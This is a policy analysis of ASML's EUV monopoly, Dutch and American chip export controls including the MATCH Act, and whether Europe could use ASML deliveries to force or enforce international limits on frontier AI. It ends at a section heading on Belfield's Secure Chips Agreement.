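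The American rules of December 2024 exempted shipments from the Netherlands because Dutch controls were already close to the American ones. The rules still covered ASML machines re-exported from third countries. A month later, the Dutch government announced further controls on certain measuring and inspection tools, which took effect in April 2025.

The Dutch have held out longest on servicing. In March 2024 Estevez said publicly that the United States was urging allies to stop maintaining key equipment in Chinese fabs. The Netherlands has never agreed to a general ban, and ASML's engineers were still working in China in late 2026. This refusal protected a steady source of income for ASML and preserved most of the output of China's advanced fabs, which is why Congress later made servicing central to the MATCH Act.

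### What the negotiators remember

Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, chose ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning one where the theory has its best chance of success. If control of a chokepoint gives any small country leverage, the Netherlands should have it, as home to the only maker of EUV machines. Failure there would cast doubt on weaker cases, such as a country that makes one of several competing chip materials.

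Dylan spent a few weeks researching the 2022–24 talks and interviewing senior former officials from both sides. The study sorts their answers on whether the Netherlands would have acted when it did without American pressure, where Dutch leverage came from, and why Washington held back from using the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) against ASML's immersion machines.

The interviews supported the view that the Netherlands would not have introduced the controls on its own at that time. One former American official said that the United States was "forcing them to". If so, the two governments had something to bargain over. ASML was earning a lot from Chinese customers, and Dutch policy on China had focused on reducing imports of critical goods rather than limiting exports.

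The interviewees did credit the Dutch with some leverage, from ASML itself but also from a small group of officials who could argue the technical details with the Americans, close cooperation between the government and the company, and Rutte's personal attention to the talks. Better-informed negotiators can get a clearer exemption or a more workable definition without making threats. This would explain the Dutch results fairly well, since most concern timing, wording and who issues the licence.

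The evidence suggests that the United States held back the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) for reasons other than fear of Dutch retaliation, which no former American official mentioned. American officials regarded the rule as available throughout the talks, and one called it a "pistol on the table". The most important reason they gave for not using it was the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies. Some also worried that European companies would remove American parts from their products.

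A simple condition helps to explain how a monopoly can matter so little. The United States would give way to the threat of a halt in shipments if

$$p \times H > G$$

where $p$ is the probability, in American eyes, that the Dutch would carry out the threat, $H$ is the harm that a halt would do to the United States, and $G$ is what it would lose by giving way. Suppose that a halt would cost the United States $100 billion and giving way would cost $5 billion. Washington should then concede as soon as it sees more than a 5% chance of a halt. ASML's monopoly makes $H$ very large, but the interviews suggest that the officials put $p$ close to zero. One of them found it hard even to imagine the Dutch retaliating.

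The worry about American parts complicates the finding, because Washington would lose some of its future control over ASML's exports if the company replaced its American components. Europeans could respond to pressure this way, though it wouldn't be retaliation in the ordinary sense, and American officials took this into account. The latent threat that influenced them was slow and commercial, and didn't involve stopping EUV shipments.

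Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions to have real leverage:

1. It controls an asset that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for long enough, whether the leading power retaliates in the same supply chain or in another field such as finance or defence.

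ASML clearly meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, because a halt could hurt the whole American AI industry but might also ruin Europe's largest technology company. The Netherlands looks weakest on the third, because ASML needs American software and light sources from San Diego, and the Dutch rely on the United States for their defence.

The second condition seems too strict, because a small country can win a dispute that harms it more than its opponent if it cares enough about the result. During its fishing dispute with Britain in 1975–76, Iceland threatened to close the NATO base at Keflavík, although the base also protected Iceland. Fish mattered far more to Iceland than to Britain, other NATO members wanted the dispute to end, and Britain accepted most of Iceland's demands. The Netherlands never cared as much about selling immersion machines to China as Iceland did about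 fishing.

The evidence in *Challenges to Chokepoints* is also limited, because it is a preview of a forthcoming paper and its interviewees are anonymous former officials remembering events from two or more years earlier. Americans who took part in the talks have some reason to say that they could have imposed their will at any time. They served mostly under Biden, so their respect for alliances is a poor guide to how the Trump administration would behave. The finding about retaliation concerns one decision, when to use the FDPR, in talks where the Dutch apparently made no threat. It is good evidence that a monopoly alone does not frighten Washington, but not of what American officials would have done if a Dutch minister had credibly announced a halt.

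### The MATCH Act

For several years the United States introduced stricter controls first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. Congress now considers that grace period over, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. When Senator Pete Ricketts announced the bill in April 2026, he complained that American controls were stronger than those of close allies and that this put American companies last (Office of Senator Ricketts (2026)). Restricting American companies first was a concession that had helped to win over the Dutch in 2022, and by 2026 it had become an argument for forcing them to catch up.

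Under the bill, American officials first list the equipment that China cannot make in adequate quantity and quality, and the Chinese fabs that need restricting. They then ask allied governments to adopt equivalent controls. At the deadline, they report to Congress on which allies have complied. For those that haven't, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to their machines, either directly or by restricting what the manufacturer may do with American components.

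Allies get different amounts of time under the two main versions, the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House committee version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline after enactment | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
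| Servicing at listed Chinese fabs | US licence, with a policy of refusing it | US licence |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, for example, the Senate's deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the House's on 17 August. On the normal timetable, the EU could reach a finding under its Anti-Coercion Instrument before the House's deadline, but it would miss the Senate's unless Washington granted an extension.

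The Senate bill covers every immersion machine, including the older models that Dutch officials can still license for ordinary chips. It defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, calibration and training as well as repairs. It exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, from the countrywide ban.

A ban on sales alone would have little immediate effect on the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which have already stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reports. Their stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since late 2023, and Chinese fabs now own 340 or more, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese buyers benefited greatly from the years Washington and the Netherlands spent negotiating over each model.

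ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. China provided only 19% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so this figure probably includes lost machine sales too. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

### Has the bill become part of the defence act?

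The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), but the bill then stalled. It looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over banned Nvidia chips reaching China strengthened the supporters of tighter controls (Reiners, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, 2026). On 12 November, three House committee chairmen called for Congress to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law.

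By 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to add the chip measures to the defense bill, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, and he gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, also reported his support. Congress had not released the final text, both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

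It was possible but unlikely that Congress would remove the MATCH Act from the defence bill at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to leave another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence package. But the MATCH Act had already survived the negotiations between the House and Senate, when the White House usually asks for such changes, and Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for over half a century.

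Even if the law passes, it would be unclear how strictly the United States would enforce it. Reiners expects the White House to have some discretion over enforcement, and Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping. ASML could therefore escape the harshest rules for a while and face them later under another president. This makes planning difficult, because a machine ASML sells today may need maintenance for decades.

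### What Dutch opposition has achieved in 2026

The Netherlands tried cooperation before open opposition. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act and sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to make the chip and AI supply chain less dependent on China. The US State Department had started the group in December 2025, with the Netherlands as a non-signing partner. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* calls Dutch membership a strategic success for the United States.

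The founding declaration is not binding, and membership requires no payment. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes the group as a diplomatic forum in which the two countries can continue to negotiate, with possible benefits for Dutch research and investment. The Netherlands gave up little by joining, but it got no promise about the MATCH Act. Because it had already signed, it could not use its signature to bargain when the bill came back in November.

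That month the Dutch foreign ministry called the extraterritorial parts of the bill unacceptable. Sjoerdsma said the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven". The Dutch royal family had also joined the lobbying. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the government was focused on stopping the bill from passing (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Five days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended European controls as effective, saying there was "no leakage" (Euronews 2026, *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe*).

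Congressional leaders backed the bill anyway. According to Eastland, they did soften one provision so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face an outright ban. The Dutch had objected to this provision, so they may deserve some of the credit. But American toolmakers earn an even larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, and they had their own lobbyists in Washington. The benefit of the change also depends on which licences Commerce is willing to grant.

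Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Neither he nor his ministers had publicly linked the bill to shipments of EUV machines.

### Nexperia and the cost of offending Beijing

The Netherlands also has to consider China's response, as the 2025 case of Nexperia showed. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, was on the American export blacklist. On 29 September, Washington announced a rule that extended the blacklist to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. The next day, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared the loss of European production and know-how. Dutch court documents showed that American officials had warned in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive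 would probably have to go if the company wanted an exemption, although the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China. Nexperia's plant there packaged about 70% of the company's products. Carmakers kept small stocks and couldn't switch suppliers quickly because they must test a replacement part before putting it in a car. By the end of October, Honda had cut production in North America and Volkswagen had warned of possible stoppages.

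The Dutch had started the dispute, but Trump and Xi arranged the first relief. China began to allow exports again after the two met in South Korea on 30 October. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November, calling this a gesture of goodwill. Supply remained unreliable because the Dutch and Chinese parts of the company had stopped cooperating.

These chips sell for a few cents each and are much easier to make than anything that depends on EUV, but they gave China more immediate leverage than the Netherlands has ever got from ASML. The shortage came within weeks and hit important European employers, and Beijing was plainly willing to accept some damage to its own exports.

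Ending service to Chinese fabs could provoke something similar. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* warns that the Dutch are exposed to retaliation, and Reiners thinks Beijing might make an example of them to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. ASML could face legal action in China for obeying American rules, and it might lose its remaining business there. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times expects ASML's machines there would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the new Chinese DUV maker, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

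### Does any of this apply to restricting the United States?

Since 2018, Washington has asked the Netherlands to withhold machines from China, and it could turn to American law if the Dutch refused. In a dispute over American AI, Europe would be withholding machines that the United States wants TSMC and Intel to have. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the "pistol on the table" in 2023, would be of little use to Washington in that dispute because American law cannot make ASML ship a machine.

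That is the main reason to think the Dutch record understates Europe's potential leverage. Another is that the stakes would be higher. Dutch governments were defending one company's sales to a country they increasingly distrusted, and they could give way without great harm. A European government that believed frontier AI endangered its own population might accept much larger losses. The interviews provide little evidence of how Washington would treat a partner that held this belief.

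In other ways the record overstates Europe's leverage. The Dutch could refuse an American request simply by letting ASML keep selling, yet they conceded most of what Washington asked. To restrict the United States, they would have to stop sales to their own allies, a far more hostile act. The United States would also resist harder, because its AI industry matters more to it than the number of immersion machines in China. It restrained itself under Biden largely out of regard for its alliances, and a Dutch embargo would remove that motive.

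China's use of rare earths in 2025 is a closer precedent. These metals are essential for strong magnets, and China refines around 90% of the world's supply. On 9 October it announced export controls, modelled on the American de minimis rule, that could cover foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. European companies suffered as well as American ones. Within weeks China and the United States reached a truce. China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended its rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries, both for a year.

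So a supplier can make Washington withdraw a security measure. But China had already shown that it would carry out such threats, it does not depend on the United States for its defence, and it asked Washington only to suspend a rule that was a few weeks old. Europe would be asking the United States to limit an industry on which American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

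## Could Europe use ASML to force an AI agreement?

Europe probably could not force the United States and China into an AI restraint agreement by withholding ASML's machines. An embargo would immediately reduce ASML's sales but would take more than a year to reduce chip output, and Washington could retaliate within days. A ban on EUV machines would also not take away anything China has now, since it has no EUV machines. A coalition of chip-supplying countries would have a better chance, but some of the necessary members depend on the United States for their defence.

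### How the idea developed

Yglesias suggested in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (September 2022) that ASML could be a way to regulate AI. He was concerned that careful AI companies lose ground to careless ones unless a rule binds both, and that an American rule would not bind Chinese companies. He wrote that every fab making modern chips used EUV machines, so control over one Dutch supplier might reach all AI developers.

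That reasoning is weaker now that Chinese fabs make AI chips without EUV. A ban on EUV exports would restrain American developers but not Chinese ones, the outcome Yglesias wanted to avoid.

A blunter version, posted online in late 2025, was that the EU could hold AI development hostage by halting exports of ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics, regardless of what the US government wanted. On 13 December, about 25 people protested in Amsterdam with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). They wanted the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to customers who commit to the moratorium, accept independent verification and require the same of their own business customers. The last condition is essential because TSMC, an ASML customer, makes chips but trains no frontier models.

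PauseAI says in *Building the Pause Button* that an international agreement is the only way out of the AI race. Its demand to ASML therefore depends on a moratorium that customers could join, and governments have not created one.

### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, the philosopher Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, called for much wider limits on ASML's exports. According to *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026), they would let ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose AI work is peaceful, sustainable, "safe" and "democratically controlled".

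Their main target was Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies are planning in Texas. It could cost as much as $119 billion, and Intel has joined as a partner, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject*. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the company's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 take Terafab into account, as *ASML уже подстраивает свои мощности под Terafab* (2026) reports. Some ASML employees objected when the company invited Musk to address an internal conference, according to NL Times' *ASML invites Elon Musk to internal tech event, prompting employee backlash* (2026).

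Terafab suits a conditional ban unusually well because the chipmaker and the AI developer would have the same owner. Refusing TSMC a machine because its customer's customer is reckless would be much harder to justify. But the ban would only deny Musk a private supply of chips. It would not stop his AI work, because his AI company, xAI, could still buy chips made elsewhere, and Intel could make chips for him in its own fabs.

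Van Gerven shares the two writers' worries about AI but argues that only international agreements can provide meaningful safeguards. This is a good objection to an embargo meant to replace an agreement, but it doesn't apply if the purpose of the embargo is to get an agreement.

The most radical proposal is in the newspaper column "From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders…", reposted by Formosa Deportiva, which calls for the EU to ban all exports of ASML's machines. The column considers an international agreement unlikely because every country fears being at the mercy of whoever wins the AI race. The ban would therefore serve as the restraint itself, rather than as leverage for an agreement, and would give regulators and lawmakers time to catch up.

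Two other proposals have different aims. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded a non-profit focused on AI risk, wants countries to negotiate a halt to advanced AI, including advanced chip production. AllMind's *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can* summarises his article, which names TSMC and ASML as critical points in the supply chain. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wants Europe to use ASML to put pressure on President Trump. Ryan's plan could succeed even if American companies kept building frontier AI at full speed, as long as Trump made concessions to Europe on other matters.

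### What would have to be true

The strongest case for forcing an agreement rests on four premises:

1. AI developers need a continuing supply of ASML's machines.
2. Nobody can replace those machines quickly.
3. European governments would stop deliveries and keep them stopped.
4. The governments under pressure would accept limits on AI before Europe gave up.

The case fails if any of them is false. The first two are mostly true of the United States and its chip suppliers, but the other two are doubtful.

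### Do AI developers need new machines?

American developers need new machines to expand as fast as they plan to, but existing machines would keep producing AI chips for years. The columnist's prediction that a ban would make the AI industry "tread water" is therefore wrong for at least the first few years.

China is a larger gap in the argument. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. To pressure Beijing, Europe would have to withhold DUV machines, parts and repairs. The MATCH Act would largely remove this option, because American law would already have ended those sales. Europe could offer to resume them, but Washington would have to agree.

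The United States is unlikely to accept a limit that does not also bind China. An embargo might give the US more reason to want a limit on both countries, since it could no longer count on outbuilding China. But China would have less reason to accept one, because it would be catching up.

### Could others replace ASML?

Other companies are unlikely to supply EUV machines in quantity before the early 2030s, assuming fabs outside China can still buy from ASML. If they couldn't, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would all have an urgent reason to pay for a replacement.

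The French economist Emmanuel Combe compares an export ban to trade protection, because it removes local manufacturers' strongest foreign competitor from their home market. He cites research by the economist Réka Juhász on Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which showed that the French regions most protected from British competition mechanised their cotton spinning much faster than the others. Combe also gives an example of a ban that worked. During the Cold War, Western countries refused to sell the Soviet Union their best computers, and Soviet electronics fell further behind.

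The United States and its Asian allies would start from a far better position than the Soviet Union did. The EUV light source is made in San Diego, Canon and Nikon have decades of experience in lithography, and rivals could hire ASML's American engineers. Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma* notes that Britain banned exports of key machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, still carried the designs to America in his head in 1789.

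Replacing Zeiss's mirrors would still take years, so an embargo might last long enough to hurt. But Europe could not expect to use it twice. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj compares this kind of leverage to a bee sting because using the leverage destroys it. He also points out that ASML keeps its lead by working closely with its best customers, so an embargo would slow ASML's progress and help its rivals.

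### Would Europe stop the machines?

The Dutch government has spent 2026 trying to protect ASML's sales. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament in November that the government would do everything in its power to stop the MATCH Act, according to *US' policy recklessness to stifle Europe's interests* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, says in Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026) that Europe should have protected the company better from American interference. A general embargo would damage ASML's sales far more than the bill that Wennink and the government both oppose.

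Casteels (2026) argues in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that the monopoly would give Europe leverage only if European countries acted together on export controls. The Netherlands could begin an embargo by itself, because it issues the licences, but it would need the other countries once the retaliation began.

guywj also doubts that Western governments know how to enlist their own companies in such disputes. ASML's cooperation matters less for an export ban, which requires only a refusal from the minister, than for a withdrawal of service, which its engineers would have to carry out. He adds that founders may avoid a country that uses its most successful companies this way, a cost that would outlast the dispute.

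The columnist answers that an embargo would serve Europe's interests because Europe would stop falling behind in AI computing, but that doesn't follow. In the earlier example of a two-year embargo, suppose that the United States has 75% of the world's AI chips and Europe has 5%, and that each gets the same share of new chips as it has of existing ones.

| | United States | Europe | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
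| At the start | 45 GW | 3 GW | 42 GW |
| After two years, no embargo (84 GW added) | 108 GW | 7 GW | 101 GW |
| After two years, embargo (70 GW added) | 98 GW | 7 GW | 91 GW |

The gap more than doubles in both cases, and Europe's share remains at 5%, though it could fall during an embargo. Dada notes in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* that scarce chips already go first to American buyers with confirmed orders, and American officials would hardly ask Nvidia to put European customers ahead of them.

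ASML's plans suggest that Europe's leverage will not shrink in the next few years, though the columnist also says that Europe must use it now or lose it because every exported machine makes fabs less dependent on the next one. If fabs have 300 EUV machines at the start of 2027, the 85 planned for that year would add 28%. The 110 planned for 2028 would add 29% to the resulting 385. An embargo starting in 2028 would therefore withhold as large a share of capacity as one starting in 2027.

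European governments might change their minds after a disaster. If an AI system helped someone attack a European city, voters might accept an embargo that seems absurd in 2026. The same disaster might also persuade Washington to negotiate, and Europe would then have less need to coerce it.

### Who would give way first?

The 85 EUV machines planned for 2027 are worth €20.4 billion, at about €240 million each. Roughly half of that would normally cover production costs, including payments to suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf in Germany and VDL in the Netherlands. These companies make specialised parts for ASML that they could not quickly sell to anyone else. A ban on all ASML exports would cost far more. Less than 1% of the company's revenue of over €32 billion in 2025 came from Europe, according to Casteels.

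The lost EUV sales, about €20 billion, would equal about 1.7% of Dutch GDP (around €1.2 trillion), though part of the loss would fall on other countries. They would equal about 0.1% of the EU's GDP. European governments could afford to compensate ASML and its suppliers if they shared the bill, but it would be about a tenth of the EU's annual budget, so they would have to find the money outside that budget.

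American retaliation could cost more than the lost sales. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so a tariff that cut this by a tenth would cost exporters €53 billion a year in sales. The columnist expects Washington to cut ASML off from its American suppliers. This would add little pressure while Europe's embargo kept ASML from exporting, but it would hurt the company badly if the embargo later ended.

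Washington's quickest way to pressure Europe may be to restrict its access to AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest model (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). Casteels reports that Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks. American companies also provide more than 65% of Europe's cloud computing, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Restricting these services would cost American companies a lot of revenue, but it would disrupt European offices and hospitals the same day.

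The harm to the United States could be larger than the harm to Europe, but it would come later. If 40% of the 85 machines worked on AI chips, and a gigawatt's worth of chips took 3.4 machines, the embargo would remove 10 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year. Data centres for these chips would have cost about $500 billion. But a machine due for delivery in early 2027 would not have produced saleable chips until 2028, so the United States would have about a year to make Europe back down before chip output suffered.

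Financial markets might shorten that year. Investors value AI companies for their future growth, so their share prices could fall as soon as Europe announced an embargo. The fall might not last, because a chip shortage would raise chip prices and the value of existing data centres.

A dispute between Japan and South Korea is the closest precedent for a supplier putting pressure on an ally. In July 2019, after South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War, Japan tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korea needed. South Korea responded by paying for domestic substitutes and announcing that it would leave a military intelligence agreement with Japan, though it stayed in. Japan removed the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the victims through a domestic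 fund. The precedent is imperfect because Japan kept granting licences and South Korean fabs kept running. Still, the dispute took more than three years and a change of government to settle, even though it mattered much less to South Korea than AI does to the United States.

guywj reaches a similar conclusion about the Netherlands, which he calls "outgunned" once American finance, cloud services and military protection enter the dispute. Europe would also be demanding something unusually large. Washington would have to restrain an industry that it considers vital to its security, and then keep to the agreement after ASML's deliveries had resumed.

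### ASML's position and the chance that it would leave

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, accepts that governments may restrict some technologies for legitimate security reasons, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*. He also says the Dutch government makes its own decisions about exports to China. ASML has therefore accepted the principle an AI embargo would need, that the state may block its sales for security reasons.

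In most other respects, the company wants the opposite of what campaigners ask for. Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market* reports Fouquet as saying that the EU should ease its AI rules to keep up with the United States and Asia. In May 2026, ASML and six other European technology companies called on governments to protect the conditions for European technological leadership (ASML, 2026). ASML's growth plans depend on chipmakers buying far more machines for AI.

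ASML has been aware of the question of its moral responsibility for AI since at least 2015. An article on its website, *If superintelligence happens, how can we get it right?* (Hofman, 2015), quotes the academic Pim Haselager joking that ASML would share the blame if superintelligence took over.

If the Dutch government imposed an embargo, ASML would probably challenge it in court and might threaten to move. A similar threat worked in March 2024, when the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and technical education around Eindhoven after ASML warned that it might expand abroad.

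Moving the existing factories would be much harder than expanding elsewhere. ASML would need new cleanrooms and trained staff, and Zeiss would still make the mirrors in Germany. Dutch export controls also cover the technology for building the machines, so the minister could refuse to let ASML transfer it. An embargo of a few months would therefore not drive existing production out of Veldhoven. But ASML could build its next factory in the United States, where it already makes the light source. A later Dutch government would then control fewer of its machines.

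### A total ban, a conditional ban or a pause

Europe could ban all EUV exports, supply only buyers who accept certain conditions, or pause deliveries for a few months. The costs in the table are based on the 85 machines planned for 2027.

| Measure | Direct cost to ASML | Pressure on AI developers | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total ban | About €20 billion a year | Strong, but after a year or more | Washington has time to retaliate |
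| Conditional ban | Low while other buyers are waiting | Depends on how many chipmakers refuse the terms | Excluded developers can buy chips from approved fabs |
| Three-month pause | About €5 billion, mostly delayed | Very weak | Fabs receive warning of a longer embargo |

AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders*, a short comment on the column, objects that a total ban would hit European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States. The conditional ban would do less harm to European industry, because during the present shortage ASML could sell a machine that one customer refused to the next. Competition between chipmakers would also help Europe, because if TSMC rejected the terms and Samsung accepted them, Samsung could receive machines meant for TSMC. But under PauseAI's version, Samsung would have to impose the terms on its own customers and might lose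 those customers to TSMC. Washington could also copy the EU's Blocking Statute and forbid American companies to accept the conditions.

A conditional ban also fits Dutch export law better, because officials are supposed to judge each application on its merits. But "democratically controlled" and "safe" are too vague for a licence. Officials would need criteria they could check, such as whether a developer allows outside inspectors to examine its largest training runs.

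A pause in deliveries would be useful mainly as a signal. A three-month pause in 2027 would delay about 21 machines, but ASML could build and store them in the meantime, so the effect on chip supply would be slight. The pause would show Washington that Europe was willing to stop deliveries, which American officials have had little reason to believe. If Europe then resumed deliveries without a concession, it would undermine that signal, and chipmakers would already have begun to stockpile spare parts.

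### Could middle powers act together?

The Netherlands would be less exposed if other countries acted with it. Under one proposed treaty, middle powers (countries with some economic weight but no realistic chance of winning the AI race) would try to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of those countries' AI services. If a country's research became more dangerous, members would impose sanctions and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, though they seem unlikely to use it against a nuclear power.

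Members would agree in advance which actions trigger which penalties, and impose them together. Washington would find this threat easier to believe than a Dutch embargo because governments would already have committed themselves. It would also have to spread its retaliation across many countries instead of directing it all at the Netherlands.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU has about 18% of GDP but only 5.5% of population. Adding Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea would bring GDP to about 28% but population to only 9%. India has almost 18% of the world's population, so it and the EU alone could narrowly pass both thresholds. Control over chips depends on the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply most of the critical inputs but together would miss both thresholds.

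A coalition that included Japan and South Korea could cut chip output much faster than the Netherlands could alone. A fab can keep using its EUV machines for years, but it constantly needs fresh photoresist, the light-sensitive film that coats each wafer. PauseAI points out that Japanese companies dominate the photoresist market. South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory for AI chips. If both countries stopped their exports, fabs elsewhere could run short within months.

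Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would be difficult to persuade to join, because they rely on American military protection and their companies earn a great deal from the AI boom. Some advocates of a middle-power coalition also want it for a different purpose. Dada proposes that the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and others work together to secure access to American frontier models, and that Europe raise its share of computing power to 20%. These countries would have to decide whether to use their leverage to get more AI or to limit it.

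They could not postpone that decision for long. The treaty's designers think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough early on, but they warn that once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. So the coalition would need to form while the danger still looked distant, when its members would be least willing to risk a confrontation with Washington.

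## How would Europe enforce an agreement that others had signed?

If the United States and China accepted limits on frontier AI, Europe could help enforce them by controlling who gets ASML's machines, parts and repairs. This would work fairly well against a country that stayed outside the agreement and tried to build advanced fabs, or against a signatory whose fabs secretly made extra AI chips. It would do little to stop a developer from breaking a training limit with chips it already had. Someone would also have to establish that a breach had occurred, and the most detailed draft treaty leaves that decision to the United States and China.

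### The supplier's tasks

The Dutch government would start by licensing machines only to countries that had joined. It already decides on most EUV exports, so the treaty would change its criteria more than its procedure. It could refuse a buyer whose government had not signed, without having to show that the machine would be dangerous there.

Each licence would require the fab to report how many AI chips it made and who received them, admit inspectors, and leave the machine where ASML installed it. If a fab in Taiwan ignored these conditions, the Dutch government could do little except refuse the parts and upgrades the fab would need later. The conditions would therefore work only while the fab still needed ASML.

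ASML would also have to keep a register accounting for every machine it had delivered, including those its customers had retired. Inspectors would hold a copy and check it against the machines themselves. This would make a secret EUV fab very hard to run, but it would not show what the declared fabs were making, so inspectors would also need those fabs' production reports.

After a confirmed breach, the Dutch minister would suspend deliveries. He could first withhold new machines, which would take more than a year to affect chip output, and then withhold parts and service, which would probably reduce output within months.

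### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, has written a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, each able to block any decision. A technical body under the Council would monitor compliance.

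Article VI covers chip production. The technical body tracks each new AI chip from the fab until someone installs it in a declared data centre, and a fab that it cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. The article also sets rules for sales:

| What is for sale | To a party | To a country outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both consent | Presumption of denial |
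| Other advanced chips (28 nanometres or finer) and equipment for them | No restriction under this article | Only with authorisation |

Equipment gets stricter treatment than chips because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Before consenting to a sale, the Council members therefore have to assess whether the buyer's country might divert the machine or withdraw from the agreement.

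The same EUV machine can print AI processors and phone chips, so an annex would have to specify which row of the table it belongs in. If every EUV machine counted as equipment for AI chips, ASML could not supply TSMC without Beijing's consent. The draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections through a special arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities, but China could still block the growth of Taiwan's main industry. Washington would probably insist on approving a yearly quota of machines in advance.

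Two other provisions would restrict ASML. The Council may cap the world's annual production of AI chips, which would reduce demand for new machines. Article VIII restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI chips, and the technical body decides whether to monitor or prohibit such work. ASML might need that body's permission to develop a faster scanner.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

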